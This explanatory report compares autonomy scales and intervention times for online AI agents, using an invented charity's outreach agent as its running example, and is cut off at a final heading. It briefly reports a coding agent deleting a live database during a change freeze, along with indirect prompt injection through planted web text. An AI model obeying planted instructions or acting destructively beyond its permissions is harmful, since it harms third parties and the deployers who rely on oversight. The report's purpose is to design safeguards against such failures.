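# Setting levels of autonomy and intervention times for AI agents that act online

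## What online agents do and how their autonomy is described

AI agents are AI systems with tools that let them take actions, such as sending messages, running code or making purchases. Online agents act on the internet, where they post under an account, write to people, fill in forms, pay for things, and change or remove files. Most run on a large language model, which uses the result of each action to choose the next. An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that starts it and is responsible for it. Before the agent starts, the deployer must decide which actions it may take without asking, and how soon a person must be able to stop it when something goes wrong.

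Researchers and companies do not agree on what else the word "agent" implies. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two leading developers' definitions. OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", emphasizes completing the task. Anthropic's emphasizes control, and covers systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. The ambiguity affects users too. Lassiter and Bent report a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their own role while an agent worked, and some misunderstood when they had to take over.

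### The charity's outreach agent

Take an invented case, a small charity that deploys an agent to do its outreach. The agent can do five kinds of thing:

- It reads the web, including news stories and the comments under the charity's posts.
- It posts on the charity's social media account.
- It emails the charity's 5,000 supporters.
- It spends up to $50 a day on advertisements.
- It deletes old posts, and supporter records that look out of date.

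These actions affect different people in different ways. Emails and posts affect third parties, meaning people who neither deployed the agent nor used it. These include the supporters who open the emails, the strangers who see the posts, and anyone a post wrongly accuses. An advertisement also reaches strangers, and it costs the charity money, up to a limit. A deletion may cause no trouble for months, until a staff member looks for the record.

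Reading changes nothing outside the agent, but it gives attackers a way in. A web page can contain instructions planted for agents to follow, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) count many recent incidents as attacks of this kind in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a risk-scoring scheme for organisations that build their own agents. An agent that can only read can do little with a planted instruction, whereas the charity's agent could pass it on to 5,000 people.

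### Autonomy, agency and capability

Autonomy is how far the deployer lets an agent act without a person's involvement. Agency is what the agent is able to do, given its tools and permissions. Capability is how well it does those things, which developers usually measure with benchmarks. People often confuse the three, assuming that a more capable agent with more tools must also be more independent.

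*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates how an agent's agency can differ from its autonomy. It describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator. This agent has little agency because it cannot even open a web page, but it has high autonomy because it can run all day in the background of an application, doing many calculations without supervision. By comparison, an agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

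The charity can change each property separately. If it withdraws the agent's access to the mailing list, agency falls. If it keeps the access but has staff approve every mailing, autonomy falls. If it switches to a better language model under the same permissions and rules, only capability changes. Liu and colleagues make the same separation when they score agents, giving one mark for the level of human supervision and another for "action authority", which ranges from read-only access to full power to carry out transactions.

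Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, and they sort it into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Capability alone does not determine the level, since even a very strong agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. In their account, capability can still influence the choice of level. A weak agent can safely run alone on a simple, narrow task, but few deployers would leave one unsupervised on a hard task.

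Feng and colleagues allow the "user" in their definition to be another AI system, which matters to anyone who has to answer for an agent. Under this definition, an agent that gets approval for every step from a second agent has low autonomy, even if no person has looked at either of them for a week. If autonomy is measured by a person's involvement, the same agent has high autonomy, which is surely how the charity's director would see it after a bad mailing.

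### Scales from undersea vehicles and control rooms

People divided autonomy into numbered levels long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Murky water obscures the camera's view and the link to the surface adds delay, so it made sense to give the vehicle a computer that could act alone for short periods while a person supervised.

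Their report contains a ten-level scale for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. At Level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. Over the next few levels the computer first lists options and then suggests one. At Level 5 it selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At Level 6 it selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. From Level 7 upward the computer does the whole job. It always reports what it did at Level 7, reports only if the person asks at Level 8, and reports only if it decides the person should know at Level 9. At Level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

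The scale fits the charity's mailing rather well. Level 5 is what software designers now call an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person's consent. At Level 6 the agent would announce that it will send the message at noon unless someone objects. At Level 7 the agent would send the message without waiting, and the charity would learn of it at the same time as its supporters.

Only Level 6 of the scale mentions time, and it does so loosely. How much time is "plenty" depends on the person's situation: a manager at her desk may need a minute to read the notice and object, while a manager who is asleep needs until morning. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a later version of Level 6 in which the person has a restricted time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead, a requirement that a three-second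 countdown could satisfy.

Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. Critics objected that a single scale assumes giving the computer more control always leaves the person with less, and that it assigns one number to systems that do several different jobs.

Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can set the level of automation for each stage separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

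Suppose a newspaper runs a critical story about the charity. The agent might find the story, summarise it and draft a reply, leaving a member of staff to decide whether to publish. Or the member of staff might read the story and write the reply, leaving the agent to publish it on every channel at a busy hour. Both arrangements sit somewhere in the middle of a ten-step ladder, but they fail in different ways. In the first, a bad summary misleads the member of staff, who may then unknowingly approve a false reply. In the second, she judges the story herself, and a technical error is more likely, such as the reply appearing twice.

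Parasuraman and colleagues also advise designers on how to use the model. A designer choosing a type and level of automation should first consider how it would affect human performance, then factors such as its reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions and actions. They put human performance first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing it, and can require new coordination. For example, an employee who used to write ten posts a week and now checks a hundred drafts has a different job, and may be worse at it.

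### The driving levels

The best-known scale today describes automated driving. SAE International, an association of aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle engineers, first issued it as J3016 in 2014 and has revised it several times since. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), keeps the six levels of earlier editions and describes them in plainer words. The table shows how the work is divided at each level.

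| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who takes over after a failure | Where it may operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings and momentary help at most | Driver | Driver | No automated driving |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | All the driving | System | Person, after an alert or an evident malfunction | Limited conditions |
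| 4 | All the driving | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | All the driving | System | System | Wherever a human can drive |

The machine does all of the driving at Levels 3, 4 and 5, so the amount of driving it does cannot distinguish them. Levels 3 and 4 differ in who deals with a failure, and Levels 4 and 5 differ in where the system may operate. The step from Level 2 to Level 3, which a passenger might not notice, transfers the job of watching the road from the person to the machine. A drafter of the 2021 edition told the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that the committee had wanted a very bright line at that step. Carmakers' talk of "Level 2-Plus" had no place in the scheme, because a person in the driver's seat either has the duty to supervise or does not.

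The limits in the table's last column are called the operational design domain, which means the specific conditions for which the makers designed a feature. They may concern place, type of road, weather, speed or time of day. SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), gives the example of a system that drives only inside a military base, under 25 miles per hour and in daylight.

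Level 3 is the closest to the position of someone who leaves an online agent running. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "fallback-ready user", who need not watch the road but must be able to drive and must respond to the system's requests to take over. SAE International's public chart (2021) states the duty as "When the feature requests, you must drive." The 2016 text distinguishes this readiness from monitoring by noting that people who hear a fire alarm or a ringing telephone were receptive to it but had usually not been monitoring it. Likewise, a fallback-ready user should feel a broken tie rod, part of the steering, pull the car to one side, but is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

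According to SAE International, a Level 3 system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after requesting that the person take over. The person is then supposed to take control and, if necessary, bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", for instance by parking it on the shoulder. A Level 4 system must do this itself, and the summary table in SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) specifies that it continues operating even if the human driver does not respond properly to its request.

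SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) has two limits that people tend to forget when they apply it to other machines. First, its levels describe the roles that designers intended, so a driver who ignores the road while cruise control holds the speed still has the role of driver. A level therefore assigns a duty but is no evidence that anyone can perform it. SAE International also states that the document is not a safety standard. Second, a level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car may be at Level 2 on a country road and Level 3 in a motorway jam. The document also lists "autonomous", a word now common among AI developers, as a deprecated term.

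The structure used for driving automation applies to online agents better than its numbers do. A charity that copied the structure would have to write down more than "the agent handles social media". It might specify that the agent answers routine questions about donations, in English, on weekdays between nine and five, and never in a post that names a private person. It would also name the outreach manager as the person who must respond to alerts, and state what the agent does if she doesn't. The comparison with driving is weaker for this last item, because a car stopped on the shoulder is mostly no longer dangerous, while the last email an agent sent before stopping is still in thousands of inboxes.

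### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on AI policy often describe human oversight with three phrases. Humans are in the loop if they approve each action, on the loop if they watch and can stop the agent, and out of the loop if they are not involved. Liu and colleagues use nearly the same division to score the risk from an agent's autonomy: low if a human must be in the loop for every action, medium if the agent acts and a human on the loop can intervene, and high if the agent runs with no real-time oversight.

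The phrases are handy, but "on the loop" is the vaguest of them. It covers a manager who reads each of the charity's posts as it appears, like the supervising driver of Level 2, and also a manager who is at lunch, waiting for an alert on her phone, like the fallback-ready user of Level 3. The first manager can catch a mistake that the agent has not detected, but the second depends on the agent to alert her. An agent that has misread a news story will often fail to detect the error, so she may first hear of it from an angry supporter.

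The phrase "can intervene" also doesn't specify how quickly. If the manager has a stop button on her phone, she counts as able to intervene whether she needs ten seconds or ten hours to reach it.

### Intervention time and time available

Intervention time is how long a person needs to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do, and make a stop or correction take effect. Time available is how long after the agent's action its harm can still be prevented or undone.

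Both times have to be measured from the agent's action. If an agent publishes a false post at midnight and the person sees it at eight, those eight hours count toward her intervention time. The time between her decision and its effect also counts, because she may have to find a password or wait for a platform to take the post down. Researchers have most often timed takeover, in which a person resumes control from an automated system, chiefly in cars. Takeover is usually only one part of the total intervention time.

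The time available to intervene depends much more on the action and its circumstances than on the agent. If the charity keeps a backup of its supporter records, a mistaken deletion can be repaired for as long as the backup lasts; without one, there may be no time at all. An email can do harm as soon as the first supporter reads it. For a post, the time available depends on who sees it and whether they copy it. An approval gate prevents the agent from acting until someone consents. That person has as long as the charity is willing to wait, but she might not notice the mistake.

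A deployer choosing how much autonomy to allow therefore needs to know when intervention time is shorter than time available. A person on the loop can prevent or undo the harm when it is shorter but not when it is longer, whatever autonomy level a scale assigns to the agent. The answer can differ between two actions of the same agent. The outreach manager, with her phone in her pocket, may be quick enough to halt a poor advertisement but far too slow to stop a mailing.

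## The view that each agent should have one autonomy level

The simplest way to set an agent's autonomy is to give the whole agent one level, much as a film has one age rating. Developers would know which controls to build, and buyers could compare products. Regulators could demand more testing at higher levels. If something went wrong, a court could ask whether the developer and the deployer had each taken the care required at that level.

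These groups currently have no common measure. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) observes that every definition of an AI agent involves autonomy, yet the field has no standard way to classify or measure it. The paper argues that levels would help decide where oversight should go. An agent that carries out a fixed sequence of steps may need little oversight, while one that acts independently may need rigorous safety checks and monitoring. For example, *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act covers systems with varying degrees of independence from human involvement, but the Act does not assign numbers to those degrees.

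A rating would probably help small deployers most. The charity has nobody who can audit software, but its director can read a number and look up the duties attached to it. Liu and colleagues, for example, adopt the five levels proposed by Feng and colleagues in their risk framework and call for stricter governance as the level rises.

### Five roles for the user

Suppose the charity wants its agent to help with a winter appeal, and tries each of Feng and colleagues' five levels in turn.

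At Level 1 the outreach manager is an operator. She plans the appeal, and the agent acts only when she calls on it or accepts one of its suggestions. It might propose a subject line or summarise last year's results, but she writes and sends the emails. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for expert work in which mistakes are expensive or someone must be legally accountable for them.

At Level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work. She might write to the large donors herself and leave the social media posts to the agent. They need a shared view of progress, and she can rewrite the agent's work or take over any part of it at any time.

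At Level 3, the agent takes the lead and the manager acts as a consultant. The agent plans the appeal, does most of the work, and asks her for information it lacks, such as which past campaigns annoyed supporters. She can pause it and request changes, but she may be unable to edit a post directly or take over the job. In that case, she has to explain what is wrong and wait for a new version.

As a Level 4 approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a password or her consent for a consequential action. She can set the conditions in advance, for instance by requiring her approval for any email to more than 100 people. The agent then shows her the finished email, and she accepts or rejects it. Feng and colleagues see two unsolved problems. The agent may not recognise a consequential action that nobody listed, and a bored approver may start agreeing to everything.

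At Level 5 the manager is an observer. The agent runs the appeal while she reads its activity log, and her only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything off. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of this level outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed test environments and for problems so complex that human involvement would make the result worse.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents and found a way to pause or stop 20 of them. They found no documented stop option for four others that run autonomously. Some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once.

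The five roles describe what a person can do about an agent's mistake, but not how long the person has to act. For example, a collaborator can correct a misleading post, while an observer can only shut down the whole agent.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues use a thought experiment to support their claim that autonomy is separate from capability. They imagine asking an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and describe five versions of the agent, one for each level of autonomy. All five have the same model, tools and computer to work on. At the first level the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms, and at the last the agent delivers a finished report. Only the rules of interaction differ, so the developer must have chosen the level.

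The argument is convincing when it comes to limiting a strong agent's autonomy, but removing every approval gate from a weak agent would not make it capable of running an appeal.

If a developer chooses the level, outsiders need a way to learn it. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to one set of technical specifications (the model, prompts and tools) and one operating environment.

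The developer would apply to an outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. The certificate would go in the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

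Safety testers could use certificates to decide what to examine. They would concentrate on long-term planning in a Level 4 or 5 agent, and on how a Level 2 or 3 agent decides to ask for help. Certificates would also help people who combine agents from several developers, because a team of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, and a team of only Level 5 agents would be hard to steer or audit.

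A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. This is sensible, but it doesn't suit the way small organisations get their agents. When the charity connects a purchased agent to its mailing list, the charity, not the developer, has changed the specifications. Staufer and colleagues describe the same difficulty with HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses assemble their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers have no way to inspect the underlying model. Either thousands of small deployers would have to apply for certificates, or many certificates would not match the agents in use.

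The outside body would also need a reliable test. Cihon and colleagues piloted one that rates autonomy by reading an agent's code. Feng and colleagues accept this as an easy first check but object that it doesn't measure how the agent and user interact. They suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as Level 5. If not, a standby user gives more help in each new round, starting with approvals and then advice, until the agent reaches that rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

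This procedure would misjudge a reckless agent that never asks anyone and often fails. The agent would miss the target when working alone, so the testers would add help and give it a lower level, or no level if it cannot accept help. But it would still act alone once deployed, and the charity would need a warning about that. A test of autonomy therefore also has to record what an agent does without asking.

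### Capability as a ceiling

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ties autonomy more closely to capability. Its main scale measures progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad abilities comparable to people's, by ranking systems on performance and breadth. A second scale has six levels of autonomy, named after the AI's role: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Gains in capability "unlock" the higher levels of autonomy but don't determine which level people should use. Even after cars can drive themselves anywhere, for example, a person might drive manually to learn, to take a driving test or for fun. Morris and colleagues also expect that developers may give the same system different levels of autonomy in different circumstances.

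In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) turn this relationship into a procedure for companies. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil, where engineers, lawyers and risk staff all have to review AI projects. They compare an agent to an employee who can do a job alone but still needs a manager's signature. Reviewers first assign the agent an Autonomous Capability Level, from C1 for a simple model that returns results when called to C5 for a system that could run an entire operation. This level limits the Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, which is how much freedom the organisation permits. Reviewers then choose the allowed level by considering the risk, whether actions can be reversed and who is accountable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers must redesign the system.

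Two ExxonMobil systems show the procedure in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Reviewers rated each of its component agents C3 but the whole system C4, because together the agents can pursue a goal through several steps. The company lets it operate only at A3, with a person supervising, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The second system advises engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but operates at A2, where it may only give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is installed underground. Zheng and colleagues give no error or accident rates for either system, so the cases show that reviewers can apply the scheme but not how much harm it prevents.

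Zheng and colleagues complain that earlier scales often confuse capability with permission. This criticism is unfair to Feng and colleagues, who explicitly separate the two. Zheng and colleagues usefully add that somebody in the deploying organisation must authorise the level and accept responsibility for it. At the charity, that person would be the director, who could buy a C4 agent but permit it only A2 until staff had learned to supervise it.

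The table shows the three scales side by side. The second column gives the user's role according to Feng and colleagues, the third gives the AI's role according to Morris and colleagues, and the last gives the level an organisation allows under the ExxonMobil scheme.

| Level | User's role | AI's role | Autonomy allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No AI | None |
| 1 | Operator | Tool | Person does the task and calls on the agent |
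| 2 | Collaborator | Consultant | Agent advises and takes no action |
| 3 | Consultant | Collaborator | Agent acts under supervision |
| 4 | Approver | Expert | Person sets goals and limits |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | Person sets policies |

The main appeal of levels was a shared vocabulary, which these scales do not yet provide. Depending on the scale, a Level 2 agent might post on its own while the manager writes emails, or it might be forbidden to post at all. Morris and colleagues expect a Level 5 system to determine when to consult people, whereas a Level 5 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale has no means of consulting them.

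Another scale, from Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), runs from L0 to L5 and places an agent at L3 only if it can recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, and rated them L2 because they lacked that ability. On Feng and colleagues' scale, agents that send email without asking would be at Level 4 or 5, so a buyer who saw only "Level 2" on the label could badly misjudge them.

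### Tying liability to levels

An agent's autonomy level would matter more if it decided who pays for harm the agent causes. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes this. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person must usually show that someone failed to take reasonable care. This is difficult with an agent, because several companies may have built it and nobody may have foreseen what it did. Interface suggests that courts look at who had control. At Levels 1 to 3 of its five-level scale, the user is mostly in charge and would bear most of the liability. At Levels 4 and 5, liability would shift towards the developers. Level 5 might even justify strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it was.

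Suppose the charity's agent publishes a post that falsely accuses a local landlord of fraud. The charity would be mainly liable if the manager was directing the agent's work, but the developer would bear more of the liability if the agent was running at Level 5. Interface also recommends insurance that pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. It expects developers to respond by building better controls, such as approval gates for payments, so that their products stay at a lower level.

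The model for this proposal is British law on self-driving vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a vehicle to drive itself while nobody watches the road. A person sitting ready to take control is its "user-in-charge". Under Part 2 of the Act, this person commits no offence because of how the vehicle drives while the authorised feature is on. The protection ends if the vehicle signals the person to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out. Civil claims fall under a separate 2018 law. An overview from the Scottish Law Commission explains that, under this law, an insurer pays victims without their having to prove fault.

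The Act deals with intervention time more fully than any of the agent scales. The government must require, as far as is practicable, that the user-in-charge can perceive a request to take control and has enough time to prepare and take over. The vehicle must keep driving safely in the meantime and cope safely if the person never responds. A similar rule for agents would require a developer to show that the outreach manager could realistically act on an alert before any liability passed back to her.

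The British Act authorises particular vehicle features, each for stated locations and circumstances, and specifies whether each one needs a user-in-charge. It does not give the vehicle a level, although Interface describes the British approach as based on levels of autonomy. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose joint 2022 report recommended the legislation, chose not to tie their tests to SAE International's levels. They had found during their consultations that even people working in the field understood the levels differently. So although the Act inspired level-based liability, it is better evidence for regulating each feature separately.

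Interface also acknowledges that no authority approves agents before use, so users have to take more care in choosing one. There is little evidence of how the British rules work in practice. The law firm Jones Day reports in *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) that in March 2026 the government published guidance for the first driverless commercial pilots, and that it expects the full Act to be in force only from late 2027.

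The most serious difficulty is moral hazard, in which people take more risks because someone else will pay. Interface warns that users might carelessly deploy very autonomous agents if less control always meant less liability. The danger is greater when the user can change the level. HubSpot's Breeze asks for approval by default, but Staufer and colleagues report that its customers can let automatically triggered agents run without approval. If the charity did this, it would raise the agent's level and might pass some of its own liability to HubSpot. The Automated Vehicles Act blocks the equivalent move by withdrawing protection from a user-in-charge who tampers with the vehicle to make it drive itself outside its authorised conditions. Interface would keep users responsible for the decision to deploy. This is reasonable, but a court would then have to examine the charity's choices and could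 not decide liability from the agent's level alone.

### Which function is automated

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, object to single scales because a single level doesn't show which part of a job the machine does. Lassiter and Bent list scales that use names like "partial autonomy" for a system that can do a range of tasks, without specifying the tasks. In an early attempt to fix this, Parasuraman and colleagues described four stages in 2000, from gathering information to acting.

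Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) made the criticism more forcefully in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. According to a University of Colorado Boulder summary, the myths include the beliefs that autonomy has one dimension and that it comes in distinct levels. The first belief confuses self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, with self-directedness, the freedom to act without outside control. They were responding to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in a briefing that the department abandon its efforts to define levels of autonomy and develop a reference framework instead. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the Board still wanted the military to use autonomy more aggressively.

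Current products support the critics' view. Using the five user roles, Staufer and colleagues found that a single chat product can operate at Level 1 in ordinary conversation and at Levels 3 to 5 during extended research. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spans Levels 2 to 4. HubSpot's Breeze is at Levels 1 to 3 while a business sets up its agent and at Level 5 once a change in the data can trigger it. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will lead to consequential actions.

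Defenders of levels have a good answer to part of this criticism. Feng and colleagues distinguish capability from autonomy, and ExxonMobil uses two ratings, so both avoid confusing self-sufficiency with self-directedness. Defenders can also treat the level as a ceiling, as in an autonomy certificate. A ceiling can be useful without further detail, just as a film's age rating, which reflects its most violent scene, is useful to parents who don't know which scene that is.

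A ceiling works less well as a basis for duties. Suppose the charity's agent can place small advertisements without approval but needs approval for everything else, while another charity's agent can email all its supporters without approval. Both agents could have the same ceiling, but rules strict enough for the second would unnecessarily burden the first. The charity could instead set separate levels for advertising, posting and mailing, but the agent would then no longer have one level.

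The ExxonMobil scheme already does this in part, since an agent's freedom can depend on the action while its level stays the same. At A3, an action must have a person's approval, be reversible or come with a way to limit the damage. The charity's agent could therefore correct a draft without asking but would need consent for a mailing.

Numbering the levels also makes a higher level look like progress. An article in Technology and Society criticises the driving levels as a roadmap to full automation with no assessment of whether that is desirable. Feng and colleagues agree that more autonomy does not make a better agent, and they describe suitable work for every level. Buyers may still see a Level 2 agent as an inferior Level 4 agent.

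### An operating area on the open web

The driving levels work partly because each feature has an operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed to operate in. Engineers can test a car in those conditions, and the car can hand control to the driver or stop when it leaves them. Interface concedes that driving, though complex, takes place in a somewhat bounded domain.

An agent with a web browser acts mostly on websites that other people own. Staufer and colleagues point out that these owners may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should avoid, but it was designed for search engine crawlers, and agents acting for a user often ignore it. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, because it did not identify itself as an agent.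 In 2025, security researchers found that Comet could treat text planted in a web page as commands.

Conditions online can change while the agent stays in the same place. If the charity's agent schedules a cheerful post about a sponsored swim at nine o'clock and a local child drowns at ten, the post becomes cruel even though the account, the audience and the permitted hours haven't changed.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) offers a reply by adapting the driving levels to the automation of an organisation's computer systems. It replaces the geographical area with a policy's "validity domain", the conditions under which the policy applies. The system returns to an earlier stable state instead of parking on the shoulder. A Level 3 system may carry out acts of low or moderate importance without continuous supervision, but must refer anything outside its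 domain to a person. A Level 4 system may also carry out highly important acts, but only within a bounded domain and subject to a rule about reversibility.

This works well for agents that stay inside an organisation. Breeze, for example, acts mainly on a company's own databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox that limits its effect on the outside world. The charity could treat its supporter records the same way, with a backup as the stable state. Its public work is harder to contain. Even with limits on topics and posting hours, the charity cannot return to a stable state once supporters have read an email, and it cannot list in advance what strangers will write under its posts for the agent to read.

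## The view that autonomy should be set action by action

The charity's agent can read a web page, which changes nothing, and a minute later email 5,000 people, which nobody can take back. No single autonomy level suits both actions, because it would either be so strict that the outreach manager had to approve every page the agent opened or so loose that the mailing went out before she saw it. Supporters of action-by-action control therefore give the agent more freedom on actions where a mistake would do little harm and could be undone.

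Setting autonomy action by action saves people's attention for the decisions that need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that if an agent asks for approval too often, users click "approve" by reflex, but if it asks too rarely, it can do irreversible damage.

It also gives the deployer some protection against an agent that ignores its instructions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recounts a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. The data was recovered from a snapshot the platform had kept. The vendor responded by separating development data from live data and improving its rollback.

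### Consequence and reversibility

Sandhya Arun, chief technology officer of the IT services company Wipro, sets out a simple version of the idea in an opinion piece for the Financial Express. It has four settings, based on an action's consequence and reversibility. Consequence is the effect of an error on people, finances, operations and legal obligations. Reversibility is how quickly, cheaply and completely someone can undo the action.

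| | Hard to reverse | Easy to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious consequences** | A person authorises the action | The agent may act within limits, if detection and rollback are robust |
| **Minor consequences** | The agent has narrow permissions and runs checks before acting | The agent acts alone within tested limits |

Sending the charity's winter appeal belongs in the top left. Deleting supporter records belongs in the top right if the charity has a good backup. Sending a donor a short thank-you belongs in the bottom left, because it can't be unsent but little can go wrong. Fixing a typo in an unpublished draft belongs in the bottom right.

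Real deployers would need finer divisions. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* expects a bank to also consider the amount of money. The agent would carry out small, reversible acts on its own, staff would review intermediate ones afterwards, and a person would approve anything above a threshold. The bank would bar the agent from some acts altogether. The paper leaves the thresholds to future work.

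*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds three more criteria: how urgent the action is, whether anyone can verify the result, and how exposed the action is to attackers. Urgency can justify more freedom, because an agent that finds a computer leaking data may have to disconnect it before anyone could answer a request for approval. An accountable person therefore decides in advance which urgent actions the agent may take, and those actions must be reversible soon enough for the organisation to tolerate a mistake. For the charity, exposure to attackers probably matters more than urgency, because its agent reads whatever strangers write under its posts.

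### Five classes of reversibility

The grid works only if people can agree on what is reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposes a shared vocabulary of five Reversibility Classes, with a rule for each class and software that applies the classes.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone |
| R1: restorable | The exact earlier state can return | Act, then notify |
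| R2: compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4: irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone |

R3 also includes changes to access rights, passwords, the availability of a service, and physical objects. A person may still authorise an R4 action.

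An action must meet three conditions to count as exactly restorable:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever is acting already has the authority to put that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose the agent overwrites a supporter's address. If it can restore the old address from a version history, the change is R1. If only the charity's database contractor can restore it, the change is R3. A log that lists the old address does not by itself make the change R1, because the agent may not have permission to write the address back.

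Waghmare and Sufi always class disclosure as R4 because of the condition about outsiders. This covers any action meant to deliver content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message later, because its readers may still know what it said. A deployer can move other actions to a lower class by recording a reason, but not a disclosure. Incidental notifications are an exception, so if editing a shared file happens to alert someone, the class depends on whether the edit is recoverable. Waghmare and Sufi admit that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

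When an agent proposes an action, the software looks up the tool in a registry that assigns it a class based on its broadest effect. The software then checks the request's details against an ordered list of rules. For example, a tool that can run any database command has a high class, but a rule may assign a lower one to a simple read-only query. If an action has several effects, the most serious one determines its class. A tool with no rating counts as R4 unless it has labels from a trusted source. The lookup doesn't use a language model that a planted instruction could manipulate.

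By default, the gate then refers any action in R2, R3 or R4 to a person and leaves actions in R0 and R1 to the permissions already set in the application. A deployer can move an action into R1 by arranging for a private copy of the earlier state. The software does not make this copy, but it requires confirmation that the copy exists before the action goes ahead, and it returns the action to its original class if copying fails.

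*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) draws a similar distinction between an agent's accumulated information, which a developer can always roll back, and its changes to the world, which are only partly recoverable.

### The charity's five kinds of action

Applied to the charity, the five classes give these results.

| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the web | R0 | Nothing outside the agent changes |
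| Posting | R4 | Strangers receive the content |
| Emailing supporters | R4 | Supporters receive the content |
| Advertising | R4 for a new advertisement, R2 for a small budget change | Strangers see a new advertisement; a budget change has a known maximum cost |
| Deleting | R1 to R4 | The class depends on the copy and on who can restore it |

The class of a deletion depends heavily on the deployer's preparations. Deleting a supporter's record is R1 if the agent saves a copy and can restore it, but R4 if no copy exists. Deleting an old post is harder to reverse than it looks, because the agent can republish the text but the comments may be lost.

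The table also shows why reversibility is not enough by itself. A reply giving the charity's opening hours is R4, and so is a post falsely accusing a landlord of fraud. If the charity followed the suggested rules exactly, its agent could never answer a routine question alone. Waghmare and Sufi say their classes do not replace an assessment of severity, so the charity would also need to consider severity, the grid's other question. It could then let the agent send certain routine replies without approval because they do so little harm, but it would be knowingly accepting some irreversible mistakes.

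### Tactics for regulated settings

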